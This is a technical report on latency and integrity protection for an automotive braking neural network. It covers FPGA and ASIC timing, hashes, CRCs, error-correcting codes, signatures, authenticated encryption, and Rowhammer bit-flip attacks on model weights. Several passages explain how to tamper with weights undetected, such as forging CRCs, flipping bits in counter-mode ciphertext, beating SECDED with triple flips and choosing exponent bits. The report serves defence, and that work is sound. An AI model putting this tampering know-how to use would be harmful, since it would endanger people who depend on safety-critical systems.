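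CMS collected data with AXOL1TL in 2024, and *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that it ran stably. The 50 ns figure is for an early version. According to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026), a 2025 update changed how the network scores collisions, but the network still meets the trigger's time limit.

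The triggers are good evidence that a small network can meet a very short deadline continuously, but they give little evidence of how a larger image model would perform in a car. They are also not safety systems. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) points out that a rejected collision can never be recovered, but the loss is scientific and nobody gets hurt.

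### ECON-T, a fast ASIC with rewritable weights

CMS engineers also designed a neural network for an ASIC inside the detector, where radiation is intense and power is limited. The chip, ECON-T, compresses sensor readings before sending them to the trigger. In *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression*, Di Guglielmo, Fahim and colleagues (2021) describe a network with 2,288 weights of 6 bits each that reduces 48 readings to between 48 and 144 bits. It must accept new readings every 25 ns and finish processing them within 50 ns.

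ECON-T's circuit is fixed, but its weights can be rewritten, so physicists can adapt the compression to each sensor's position or retrain the network if a sensor becomes noisy. Its designers didn't need to hardwire the weights to meet a 50 ns limit. A carmaker can likewise get a fast response from an ASIC with weights in on-chip memory, so speed alone is not a reason to give up the ability to repair a model.

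Rewritable weights can suffer bit flips, and the radiation around the chip makes these likely. *Smart sensors using artificial intelligence for on-detector electronics and ASICs* (2022) explains that ECON-T stores every weight three times and uses triple modular redundancy, a majority vote among the copies. If radiation changes a bit in one copy from 1 to 0, the other two copies still hold 1, so the vote returns 1. Storing three copies increases the network's weights from 13,728 bits to 41,184, which is practical for such a small model. The vote does not protect against an attacker who can use the normal update process, because the attacker can write the same wrong weight to all three copies.

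By 2022, the chip had been made and was being tested. The 50 ns figure is a design requirement, which is weaker evidence than a measurement on a finished chip. The table lists it with the trigger and plasma systems, including a plasma camera at Columbia University whose delay was measured directly.

| System | Size of network | Chip and clock | Model latency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, 2023 version | 2.1% of the FPGA's lookup tables | Virtex-7 FPGA, 40 MHz | 50 ns | Design software's timing report |
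| ECON-T | 2,288 weights, 6 bits | 65 nm ASIC, new input at 40 MHz | At most 50 ns | Design requirement |
| Plasma predictor | About 176,000 weights, 16 bits | Alveo U50 FPGA, 104.7 MHz | 2.64 µs | Timing simulation |
| Plasma camera | 12,910 weights, 7 bits | KU035 FPGA, 250 MHz | 7.7 µs | Oscilloscope measurement |

### The same job on a processor or GPU

Gaytan-Villarreal and colleagues also ran their plasma predictor in ordinary software. A single prediction took 608 µs on an eight-core processor and 1,085 µs on the A100, so the FPGA, at 2.64 µs, appears to be 230 and 410 times faster, respectively. However, they had no physical FPGA card, and their simulation leaves out the time spent moving data between the card and its host computer. Such transfers caused most of the GPU's delay in the quantum-computer system.

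The software could also be much faster. Chen and colleagues used a compiler to turn several DIII-D models into efficient programs for a single processor core. A model with 185,000 weights, slightly more than the plasma predictor, answered within 13 µs in 99% of cases. A more complicated one with 160,000 weights took 102 µs. These models differ from the plasma predictor, but the results suggest that good software on one core might be 5 to 40 times slower than the FPGA, rather than hundreds of times.

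That is fast enough for many control tasks. One group of models at DIII-D predicts sudden bursts at the edge of the plasma and must produce a result within 200 µs. These models took 22 µs on one core. Chen and colleagues argue that designing hardware for every model is hard to justify while researchers are still adding and changing models.

The FPGA has a clearer advantage when data arrives too quickly for a processor to handle each reading separately. Chen and colleagues note that some DIII-D sensors produce a million readings a second on each channel, which processor-based models may have to reduce to a thousand a second. An FPGA can use all of them. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) describes an FPGA that monitors for the same edge bursts and responds within microseconds.

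*Low latency optical-based mode tracking with machine learning deployed on FPGAs* (Wei, Forelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest breakdown of the delay. The researchers worked on HBT-EP, a smaller fusion device at Columbia University, and put a neural network on the FPGA that already received the camera's images. The total delay was 17.6 µs: 3 µs to expose the image, 5.3 µs to read it out, 7.7 µs to run the model and 1.6 µs to send the result. Even if the model took no time to run, the delay would be 9.9 µs. An earlier GPU system at the same device took 16 µs in total, but it handled far less data and did only one matrix multiplication. The researchers had not yet used the camera system to control the plasma.

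A model that is too large for the FPGA runs much more slowly there than on a GPU. Que and colleagues' full vision system, which uses six cameras to map the space around a car, takes about 1.3 seconds per set of pictures on their FPGA board. On a shared A100, the median is 33.5 ms, and the slowest of 2,000 runs took 57.5 ms. The board is a much smaller machine than the GPU and draws less than 7 watts while running, but a consistent response time of 1.3 seconds is still too slow for braking.

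### How far the car travels

At 100 km/h, the car covers 0.28 metres in the 10 ms allowed for a decision, but the model accounts for only part of the delay between an obstacle appearing and the car slowing down. *A Sparsity-Aware Autonomous Path Planning Accelerator with HW/SW Co-Design* (2025) also counts the time commands take to reach the car's controls over its internal network. The brakes also need time to build force. The values below are assumptions for illustration.

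| Stage | Assumed delay | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposes and sends the picture | 15 ms | 0.42 m |
| Model decides | 10 ms | 0.28 m |
| Command crosses the car's network | 5 ms | 0.14 m |
| Brakes take effect | 150 ms | 4.17 m |
| Total | 180 ms | 5.00 m |

On a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car then needs another 48 metres to stop. A chip that cut the model's time from 10 ms to 10 µs would shorten the total stopping distance of 53 metres by about half a percent. That could still matter, because if the car with the faster chip stops just short of an obstacle, the other one hits it at about 8 km/h. But a carmaker could gain more by making the brakes respond 20 ms sooner.

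A faster chip matters much more if the current one is slow or its response times vary widely. At 1.3 seconds per decision, the car would travel 36 metres before the model responded. If a model's median response time were 5 ms and its slowest response took 1.5 times as long, as on Que and colleagues' FPGA board, the car would travel 0.21 metres during that response. At the L4's ratio of 23.6, it would travel 3.3 metres.

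The camera also limits what a faster chip can achieve. Waiting for three agreeing decisions adds 20 ms, or 0.56 metres of travel, however quickly the model runs. A camera taking 1,000 pictures a second would reduce the wait to 2 ms, but the model would have to process each picture within 1 ms. With the ordinary camera, the main benefit of a quick model is spare time, which the car could use to check the weights at run time.

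### What the speed costs

Shrinking a model to fit an FPGA can take several attempts. Wei and colleagues' original network had 362,730 weights and needed more than eight times as many lookup tables as their FPGA had. Rounding the weights to 8 bits and setting 80% of them to zero still left the network four times too large. They finally reduced the input image from 128 × 64 pixels to 32 × 32 and the network to 12,910 weights. The smaller network was slightly less accurate than the original but better than the simpler methods they tried.

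Gaytan-Villarreal and colleagues removed 94.9% of their model's weights and rounded the rest to 16 bits. Rounding without further training made the model useless. After retraining, its average error for a single prediction was only 4.7% higher than the full model's. But a controller that looks ahead has to feed each prediction into the next, so the errors build up. After 100 steps, the full model scored 0.10 and the small one −0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A braking model that treats each picture separately wouldn't accumulate errors this way, but the example shows why a maker should test the reduced model in the full control system before approving it.

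Accuracy can also fall more for some objects than for others. On Que and colleagues' FPGA board, the overall score for the map of the car's surroundings fell from 32.2 to 29.9 out of 100, while the score for bicycles fell from 11.5 to 5.5. Even the original scores were poor, and the researchers say the board's ability to find pedestrians and cyclists is far below what braking requires.

A fast model can make more predictions, which is one argument for accepting less accuracy. CHEST's *Translation of Learning models into Logic for Real-Time Hardware monitoring and Security* (2022), a project plan from a US research centre, argues that many less accurate predictions can give more confidence than a few accurate ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three predictions is right 97% of the time. But errors in consecutive pictures are rarely independent.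 A model that misses an overturned lorry in one picture will probably miss it in the next two.

The remaining drawback is engineering time. Tahoori and colleagues report that current tools often require extensive manual work and expensive proprietary software, and that the people who train models and those who design chips use incompatible tools. Wei and colleagues had to rearrange the camera's pixels inside the FPGA because they arrived in the wrong order for the network. Que and colleagues' FPGA accelerator couldn't run three parts of their model as supplied, so they built special circuits for two and reworked the third, which had taken 6.7 seconds per set of pictures on the board's ordinary processor.

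Some of this work has to be repeated when conditions change. Upgrades to HBT-EP made Wei and colleagues' trained model obsolete before they could use it for control, so they needed new data and new weights. They expected to keep the same circuit design and its timing. A carmaker that fits a new camera might be able to keep its circuit design too, but if the new model needs more layers or larger images, engineers will have to redesign the circuit and measure its response time again.

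## What hashes, bit checks and encryption can prove

If the braking model's weights stay in rewritable memory, the car needs a way to detect changes to them. A parity bit can miss a change if two bits flip. SHA-256, a common hash function with a 256-bit output, is much harder to fool because no computer could search long enough to find altered weights with the same hash. But SHA-256 only shows that two files match, so the car also needs a trustworthy reference hash and an unaltered checker.

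### How hard it is to fool a hash

An n-bit hash has 2^n possible values, and a good hash function spreads files across them as if at random. A model file that changes by accident therefore has about a 1 in 2^n chance of keeping its old hash. That chance is 1 in 65,536 for a 16-bit hash and about 1 in 10^77 for SHA-256, which is small enough to ignore.

An attacker with a harmful version of the braking model can try many variants of it, looking for one whose hash matches the approved model's. The lowest bits of many weights hardly affect the output, so changing them gives the attacker a huge number of variants to hash. With an n-bit hash, each variant has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching, so the search takes about 2^n trials.

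The search is much shorter for an attacker who can choose both files. A set of 300 files contains 44,850 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 65,536 chance of sharing a 16-bit hash, so the odds of at least one match are about even. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same n-bit hash, takes about 2^(n/2) trials.

| Event | n-bit hash | 16-bit hash | SHA-256 |
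|---|---|---|---|
| A random change keeps the old hash | 1 in 2^n | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 2^256 |
| An attacker matches a given file | About 2^n trials | About 65,536 trials | About 2^256 trials |
| An attacker finds any colliding pair | About 2^(n/2) trials | About 256 trials | About 2^128 trials |

*Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same strengths for SHA-256 but adds a correction for long files. SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 512 bits, and NIST's *Hash Functions* shows that doubling the number of blocks halves the work of matching a given file's hash. The braking model has about 2^14 blocks, so matching its hash would take about 2^242 trials. For a 14 GB language model, it would take about 2^228. Neither reduction helps an attacker in practice, because even 2^128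 trials would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion hashes a second.

Collisions matter when the attacker supplies the model. A dishonest supplier could prepare a safe model and a harmful one with the same hash, let the carmaker test and sign the safe one, and then deliver the harmful one. NIST similarly judged that a collision attack on SHA-1, an older hash function, mainly threatened signatures on messages that one party prepares and another signs.

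A carmaker that buys its models should therefore avoid shortening the hash to save space. Dang notes that cutting SHA-256 to its first 96 bits leaves only 48 bits of collision resistance. Finding two models with the same shortened hash would then take about 280 trillion trials, or a little over three days at a billion hashes a second. An outsider trying to match a model that the carmaker has already approved would still need about 2^96 trials.

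### Parity, checksums and CRCs

A parity bit records whether a block contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Flipping one bit switches the count between odd and even, and flipping a second switches it back. For example, a weight of 64 is 01000000 in binary, with one 1. Flipping its top and bottom bits gives 11000001, or −63, with three 1s. Both counts are odd, so the parity check misses the change.

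A checksum adds up the data and keeps the total. Suppose a block contains the weights 5 and −100, which add up to −95. Setting the top bit of 5 turns it into −123 and clearing the top bit of −100 turns it into 28, but the total is still −95.

*Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, measures how often checksums miss such errors. The FAA (2015) offers it to aircraft designers as reference material rather than guidance. In simulations with 1,024 bits of data, an 8-bit sum missed 7% of random two-bit errors and a 32-bit sum missed 1.6%. The top bit of each value is the least protected because an ordinary computer sum discards the carry out of it. In a model, flipping that bit also changes a weight the most.

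An ordinary sum also doesn't detect values in the wrong order. A Fletcher checksum partly fixes this by keeping a second total, which is the sum of the first total's running values. For the weights 3 and 5, the running values are 3 and 8, so the second total is 11. Swapping the weights makes the running values 5 and 8, so the second total becomes 13. An attacker can still use simple arithmetic to find different weights with the same totals. For example, changing the weights 10, 90 and 20 to 50, 10 and 60 leaves the first total at 120 and the second at 230.

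A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as a string of bits, divides it by a fixed shorter string and keeps the remainder. The division replaces subtraction with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits, with nothing to carry. To compute a three-bit CRC of 1101 with the divisor 1011, the circuit appends three zeros to the data and divides 1101000 by 1011, which leaves a remainder of 001.

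CRCs are good at catching accidental errors because their designers can guarantee which errors they detect. The guarantee depends on the Hamming distance, which the university course notes *Coding Techniques* define as the smallest number of bits by which any two valid code words differ. If the distance is three, one or two bit flips cannot turn one valid word into another.

According to Koopman and colleagues, the most common 32-bit CRC detects any one or two flips in up to about 4.3 billion bits, far more than the braking model's eight million. A different divisor of the same length detects any three flips in up to 2.1 billion bits. A 14 GB model has 112 billion bits, so an engineer would have to divide it into blocks to get either guarantee. A random 32-bit hash misses only about one change in 4.3 billion, but it isn't guaranteed to catch even a single flip. For a few accidental flips,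 a well-chosen CRC is better than a hash of the same length.

The mathematics behind the guarantee also helps an attacker. A CRC is linear, so a given change to the data flips the same bits of the remainder, whatever the data was. In the small example, flipping the first data bit always changes the remainder by 101. An attacker who can reach the stored remainder can flip its first and last bits to match.

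If the attacker can't change the stored remainder, they can change the data in a way that keeps its remainder the same. XORing the divisor, 1011, into the data turns 1101 into 0110, which also has the remainder 001. With a 32-bit CRC, the attacker can change any weights and then cancel the effect on the remainder by adjusting 32 neighbouring bits elsewhere. Those bits occupy only four of the braking model's million weights, and a laptop can calculate the adjustment almost instantly.

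### Codes that repair bits

An error-correcting code locates a flipped bit so that it can be repaired. *Packet Damage*, a university text on transmission errors, explains that a Hamming code numbers the positions in a block from 1, with parity bits at the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and data at the other positions. Every position can be written as a sum of powers of two, and each parity bit covers the positions whose sum includes its own position number. Position 5 is 4 + 1, so parity bits 4 and 1 cover it. If bit 5 flips, those two checks fail, and adding their positions gives 5, the position of the bit to repair.

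This code can't correct two flipped bits. If bits 5 and 6 both flip, parity bit 4 still matches because it covers both, but parity bits 1 and 2 don't match. The circuit would then flip bit 3, which was correct. SECDED, the code used in much error-correcting memory, adds a parity bit for the whole block. After two flips, the overall parity still matches but other checks fail, so the circuit reports a double error and doesn't change the data.

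With a third flip, at position 7, the overall parity check fails as it would after a single error. The remaining checks point to position 4. The circuit flips that bit and reports a successful repair, but bits 5, 6 and 7 are still wrong. SECDED is useful against isolated accidents, but an attacker who can flip three bits in one block may get past it.

Every added check also makes the system less available. Koopman and colleagues point out that a simple check can't distinguish a flip in the check bits from a flip in the data, so it can reject good data. A braking system that shuts down after every mismatch would sometimes leave the driver without automatic braking even though the weights were correct. It would be better to reload the weights from a second copy and check again before shutting down.

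### Secret keys and signatures

An attacker who can overwrite the reference value can defeat any ordinary hash or bit check, but not a message authentication code, because computing a valid tag requires a secret key. The maker computes a tag from the model and the key, and the car repeats the computation and checks that the two tags match. Dang describes HMAC, a standard method for computing such a tag with a hash function.

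An attacker without the key has to guess the tag. If the tag has λ bits and the system allows 2^t wrong guesses before changing the key, the chance that a forgery succeeds is 1 in 2^(λ−t). With a 64-bit tag and about a million guesses, the chance is 1 in 18 trillion. With a 32-bit tag, 4,096 guesses give a chance of one in a million. Dang discourages tags shorter than 64 bits. A car could slow guessing by waiting a second after each failure, so that a million guesses would take 12 days.

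However, a car that can verify a tag must have the key, and anyone with the key can create valid tags. If all 100,000 cars shared one key, an attacker who extracted it from a single car could forge a model that every other car would accept. The maker could give each car its own key, but would then have to compute a separate tag for every update for each car.

Digital signatures avoid this problem because each car has only the public key, which can't create a signature. The maker signs the model's hash rather than the whole file. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected from overwriting, because an attacker who replaces it with their own public key can make the car accept any model they sign.

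A signature is also no stronger than the hash it relies on. If two files have the same hash, one signature is valid for both. Dang therefore rates a signature's strength as the lower of the signing method's strength and the hash's resistance to collisions.

A carmaker can combine the two methods. The car verifies the maker's signature once, when it receives an update, and then protects the weights in its memory with a tag computed using a secret key that the car generated. Computing a tag is usually quicker than verifying a signature, and a thief who extracts the key can forge weights for only that car.

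### Why encryption alone is not enough

An attacker can make useful changes to weights encrypted in counter mode, one of the most common ways to encrypt data, even though the encrypted weights look like random bits. The device encrypts a series of counter values with a secret key to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then XORs that stream with the weights. XORing the result with the same stream recovers the weights.

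Suppose a weight is 64, or 01000000, and the stream for that position is 10110101:

1. Encryption XORs the two and stores 11110101.
2. An attacker flips the top bit in memory, making it 01110101.
3. Decryption XORs this with the same stream, 10110101, and gets 11000000, which is −64.

The attacker doesn't need the key or the original weight, because flipping the top bit of any encrypted 8-bit weight raises or lowers the decrypted value by 128. An attacker who knows the weights, as with a published model, can replace the whole model. XORing the known weights with the encrypted ones reveals the keystream, which the attacker can then use to encrypt a different model of the same size.

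Slides from NIST (2023) compare the effects of flipping one encrypted bit in several encryption modes. In some modes, this scrambles the whole 128-bit block, which can hold sixteen 8-bit weights. In CBC mode, it scrambles one block and flips the corresponding bit in the next, so the attacker can still make a precise change. Researchers have used changes of this kind against encrypted FPGA bitstreams. An attacker can't easily choose what a scrambled block will contain, but one who only wants the brakes to work badly may not care which wrong weights the model gets.

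Putting a CRC inside the encrypted data does not prevent undetected tampering in counter mode, because the attacker knows how each change to the weights affects the CRC and can flip the matching bits of the encrypted CRC too. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal that encrypts a parity-based check together with the weights, which makes forgery less likely. It needs a cipher that scrambles the decrypted weights when an encrypted bit is flipped. In counter mode, the attacker could still flip two bits of the same weight and leave its parity unchanged. If a flip scrambles sixteen weights that each have one parity bit, all sixteen checks will still pass about once in 65,536 attempts.

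The proper remedy is authenticated encryption, which adds a keyed tag to the encrypted data. An archived NIST page lists counter mode among its modes for confidentiality and describes a separate mode for authentication. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2006), a draft NIST standard, specifies Galois/Counter Mode, which provides both. A device using this mode recomputes the tag and discards the weights if the two tags don't match. In the example above, the flipped bit changes the correct tag, and the attacker can't compute the new one without the key.

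The maker must also start from a fresh counter value whenever it encrypts a new version with the same key. If it reuses one, an attacker can XOR the two encrypted files to cancel out the stream and see how the two versions' weights differ. In Galois/Counter Mode, reusing the starting value can also help the attacker forge tags.

### An old model with a valid signature

Suppose the maker corrects the model that fails to recognise overturned lorries and sends out version 2. Version 1 still has a valid signature, because the maker signed it. In a replay attack, an attacker who saved a copy of version 1 reinstalls it, and every check of the hash, tag or signature passes.

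To prevent an attacker from reinstalling an old version, the maker includes a version number in the signed data, and the car stores the highest version it has installed. Once the car has version 2, it refuses version 1. The stored number has to be in memory that can only count upwards, or the attacker could reset it first. If version 2 turns out to be worse, the maker has to sign the old weights as version 3 so that the car will accept them.

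An attacker who can write to the car's external DRAM could also replay old data by saving an encrypted block with its tag, waiting for the chip to update the block, and then putting the old pair back. Lee and colleagues explain that designers include a counter in the tag's computation, such as the number of times the chip has updated that address, so the old tag no longer matches. Managing millions of counters slows an ordinary processor, but a neural-network chip accesses memory in a fixed pattern, so it needs much less bookkeeping. A braking model's weights don't change during driving, so one counter is enough for all of them.

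The tag should also cover the block's address. Otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks along with their tags. Both tags would still pass the check, but each block of weights would be in the wrong part of the network.

### Four limits that remain with any hash

A matching hash proves little if the reference hash is wrong. An engineer might compute the reference from a file that an attacker has already altered on the company's server, and the hash then protects the wrong model. An attacker might also replace the reference in the car. Storing it in read-only memory or signing it prevents this but doesn't correct a mistake the maker made before approval.

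The checker itself may also have been compromised. Every check ends with code or a circuit comparing two values, and an attacker who controls that comparison can make it always report a match. A longer hash doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to find a file with a matching hash. The checking program therefore has to be checked too, as does whatever checks it, back to the root of trust.

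A checker can also fail without an attacker. Koopman and colleagues consider a hypothetical autopilot whose error-detecting hardware fails once in ten million hours. The probability that the hardware has failed and a dangerous data error then gets through is just below the limit of one in a billion per hour on a three-hour flight, but above it after three and a half hours. They conclude that the checker needs repeated testing throughout the aircraft's life. A car could test its checker at start-up by giving it a deliberately corrupted block and confirming that it raises an alarm. This would find a broken checker, but a malicious one could detect the test and pass it.

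A match also applies to the weights only at the moment of the check. Copying can introduce errors, so Koopman and colleagues suggest checking the stored file, the transfer and the working copy separately. The transfer can even deliver correct blocks in the wrong order. If the car makes only one check, it should be of the working copy. But an attacker can still change that copy after the check, and some memory attacks exploit this gap.

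Even with unchanged weights, the car can make bad decisions, for example on a foggy road or with an altered braking threshold. The maker can guard against the altered threshold by hashing the code and settings together with the weights. Hashing can't detect a fault or Trojan in the arithmetic circuit, because neither changes the stored bits. The car could regularly run the model on a test picture and compare the score with the expected one. That would reveal many hardware faults, but not a Trojan that activates only on a particular input.

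### Finding time to check

A run-time check takes up more of the 10 ms cycle when the model is larger or the hardware is slower. We assume that the car can read and hash 2 GB a second, but the actual speed depends on the memory and on whether the chip has a dedicated hashing circuit.

| Data to hash | Time at 2 GB/s | Compared with one 10 ms cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 KB, the rewritable 1% of a mostly hardwired braking model | 0.005 ms | 0.05% |
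| 1 MB, the whole braking model | 0.5 ms | 5% |
| 14 GB, a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights | 7 s | 700 cycles |

The braking system can check all its weights before every decision if the model finishes within the remaining 9.5 ms. At 100 km/h, a car using the 14 GB model would travel 194 metres during one full check. Finishing that check within one cycle would require a checking speed of 1.4 TB a second, 700 times the assumed speed. Lee and colleagues note that designers can run many cryptographic circuits in parallel to keep up with fast memory, but that these circuits use a lot of chip area and energy.

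One response is to divide the model into blocks and hash them separately. A Merkle tree organises those hashes so that the chip needs to protect only one of them. Take a model with four blocks, A, B, C and D. The maker hashes each block, then combines the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two new hashes together produces the root hash, which the car stores in protected memory. The other hashes can stay in ordinary memory.

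To check block C, the chip hashes it, then hashes the result together with the stored hash of D. It hashes that result together with the stored hash for A and B and compares the outcome with the root. The chip reads only one block of weights and two hashes besides the root. If an attacker changes C, the result no longer matches the root. Changing the stored hashes as well doesn't help, because the attacker would have to find different data with the same SHA-256 hash at some level of the tree.

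The saving increases with the size of the model. The 14 GB model has about 3.4 million blocks of 4 KB, and its tree has 22 levels above them. Checking one block means hashing it, which takes about 2 microseconds, and then computing 22 short hashes. A flat list of the block hashes would need 109 MB of protected memory, while the root needs 32 bytes. The braking model has only about 250 blocks, so its chip could keep the whole list in 8 KB and do without a tree. Public logs use Merkle trees for a similar reason, to show that one entry belongs to a very long record.

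A hash tree doesn't reduce the work if the model needs every weight for every decision, as the braking model does, because the chip still has to hash the full 1 MB. But with a tree, the chip can check each block as it arrives and use it immediately, which shortens the time between check and use. It can also identify a damaged block and reload only that one, or accept an update to a few blocks without rehashing the rest.

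Block size matters because the chip must read a whole block to verify any part of it. Lee and colleagues explain that the blocks often don't line up with the portions of data that a neural-network chip works on, so the chip reads and hashes data it doesn't immediately need. In one study they review, choosing the blocks and portions together improved performance by up to 33%.

Another response is to check only part of the model in each cycle. If the braking system hashes 50 KB per cycle, each check takes 0.025 ms, or 0.25% of the cycle, and a full pass over the weights takes 20 cycles. A lasting change could go unnoticed for about 200 ms, during which the car would travel 5.6 metres and the system would make 20 decisions. With the 14 GB model, using 5% of each cycle for checking would cover 1 MB per cycle, so a full pass would take 140 seconds.

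Checking blocks in a fixed order guarantees that the system reaches every block by a known time, which helps it catch accidental bit flips. But an attacker who knows the order could alter a block just after its check and restore it before the next one. Choosing blocks at random makes this much riskier for the attacker, but no longer guarantees that every block is checked by a known time. If the system checks a random 5% of the blocks in each cycle, it has a 64% chance of finding one altered block within 20 cycles and a 99.4% chance within 100 cycles, which take one second.

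If the car can't check all the weights in time, it is safer to check them all slowly than to check only the layers that seem most important, because an attacker who knows which layers those are can alter the others.

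## Bit-flip attacks on weights in memory and the checks that answer them

A very small change to a model's weights can do great harm, so slow or partial checks are risky. Since 2019, researchers have shown that one flipped bit can make an accurate image classifier useless. In 2025, a team at the University of Toronto flipped such a bit in a GPU's memory from a program with no special permissions. Other researchers have designed checks that have less overhead than hashing every weight, but an attacker who understands these checks can get around some of them.

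### Why one bit can be enough

The damage depends on how the device stores the number. Many models on GPUs use 16-bit floating-point weights, a binary version of scientific notation with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. A weight of 0.0625 is 2^−4. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, which gives 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the 11 to 27, and the weight becomes 2^12, or 4,096. Flipping the lowest of the ten digit bits changes the weight by only 0.1%.

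An attacker can find a suitable bit almost anywhere, because every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as the top bit of its exponent, and most trained weights are well within that range. Flipping that bit to 1 can change a weight from 0.0625 to 4,096. The neuron then produces an enormous output that outweighs everything else the next layer receives.

Storing weights as integers limits the damage a bit flip can do. The device multiplies each stored 8-bit integer by a scale shared across the layer, so with a scale of 0.004, the integer 85 represents a weight of 0.34. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flip that turns 85 into −43, which would change this weight to −0.17. No single flip can move an 8-bit weight by more than 128 steps, about half of its range. An attacker usually needs several well-chosen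 flips to ruin such a model. The paper also notes that Tesla's self-driving chip stores all its weights as 8-bit integers.

Even an integer model contains a few larger numbers, such as biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Many systems store each bias in 32 bits because it is added to a 32-bit running total. If one step of that total represents 0.0001, flipping the second-highest bit of a bias shifts it by 2^30 steps, or about 107,000. The affected output then stays at its largest or smallest possible value, regardless of the input image.

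Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues compared random bit flips in the biases and weights of six convolutional networks, the usual type for image recognition (*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, 2026). A flip in a typical set of biases did 65 to 12,000 times as much damage as one in a typical set of 8-bit weights, measured by the average squared change in the model's scores. Biases take up so little memory that an accidental flip rarely hits one, but an attacker can aim for them.

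### The first attacks

Hong and colleagues showed in 2019 that flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 99%, as Lin, Qu and Saileshwar recount in *GPUHammer* (2025). Almost half of the weights were vulnerable. Hong and colleagues simulated the flips instead of causing them in real memory.

In the same year, Rakin, He and Fan published a search method that also works on integer models. It estimates how much each bit affects the model's errors on some test data, flips the most harmful one and repeats. DeepHammer (2020) then used Rowhammer on a real computer to flip bits chosen by such a search.

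These attacks are hard to carry out. The attacker must know the weights, and every bit they choose to flip must be stored in a vulnerable memory cell, as Abumandour and colleagues point out. If the owner retrains the model before the attack, the list of bits to flip goes out of date.

### GPUHammer

In 2025, Lin and colleagues were the first to show that Rowhammer works on the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, with its error correction turned off. They assumed that the attacker could run ordinary programs on a GPU that the victim also uses, as when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one card.

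They searched four banks, which are independent sections of a memory chip, and found eight bits they could flip. They then tested four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each flip, they made 50 attempts per model, each time placing a different weight over the faulty cell. This took about 30 minutes per model.

Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. Accuracy was between 57% and 80% before these flips, depending on the model, and fell to about 0.1% in the worst of the 50 attempts. Random guessing would do equally well, since the models choose among 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit digit bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

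The attacker didn't need many tries, although reporting the worst of 50 attempts may exaggerate how reliable an attack is. With one of the exponent flips, the largest accuracy loss reached averaged 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. The attacker also didn't have to read the weights, because almost any of them would work as a target. The experiment failed on models with 32-bit floating-point weights because none of the eight flips lined up with their top exponent bit.

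SECDED error correction would have repaired all of these flips, because each was the only one in its row. Systems often leave it off because it takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3–10% in the researchers' tests. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that Nvidia advised customers to switch it on. Some newer cards have error correction inside the memory chips and enable it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

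### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

Nvidia's advice was sound as long as flips were rare enough to occur alone. In August 2026, members of the same group published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which was due to appear at the CCS security conference in November. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards with GDDR6 memory and found a more efficient way to evade the memory's built-in defence, which refreshes rows next to heavily used ones. The table compares their results with those of earlier attacks, all with error correction off. The last column estimates how many flippable bits there would be in the memory holding a model the size of the braking model.

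| Attack | Card | Flips per GB | Average in 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | 0.02 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | A6000 | 758 | 0.8 |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000 | 72,768 | 73 |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4500 | 75,024 | 75 |
| GPUThor (2026) | A6000 | 114,488 | 114 |
| GPUThor (2026) | A5000 | 377,552 | 378 |

An attacker using GPUHammer would have to place a 1 MB model precisely to flip even one of its bits, while almost any location would contain dozens of bits that GPUThor could flip. The figures per GB are extrapolations from a few banks on each card, but they differ by several thousand times, so the comparison would hold even if the extrapolations were far off.

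The density of bit flips matters because the card appears to check its memory in small blocks. Nvidia doesn't publish its method, but the experiments indicate that the A6000 adds one byte of single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting (SECDED) code to every 16 bytes of data, which can hold sixteen 8-bit weights. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks of this size with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triples.

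They could turn error correction on only for the A6000, because the other cards were in a cloud service that didn't offer the option. Over several days of testing four banks, the A6000 reported 94 errors that it could not correct, about one per hour of the attack. It also made one silent error. They had found no triple flips on this card with error correction off, so finding none in such a test doesn't show that a card is safe.

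The silent mistake was a triple flip that the SECDED check treated as a single one. The card flipped a fourth bit, recorded a routine correction in the memory's error log and continued with four wrong bits. A hash of the whole block would have revealed the change.

The card detected the double flips, but programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 ms afterward and could use the corrupted data. A braking model would make one decision in that time.

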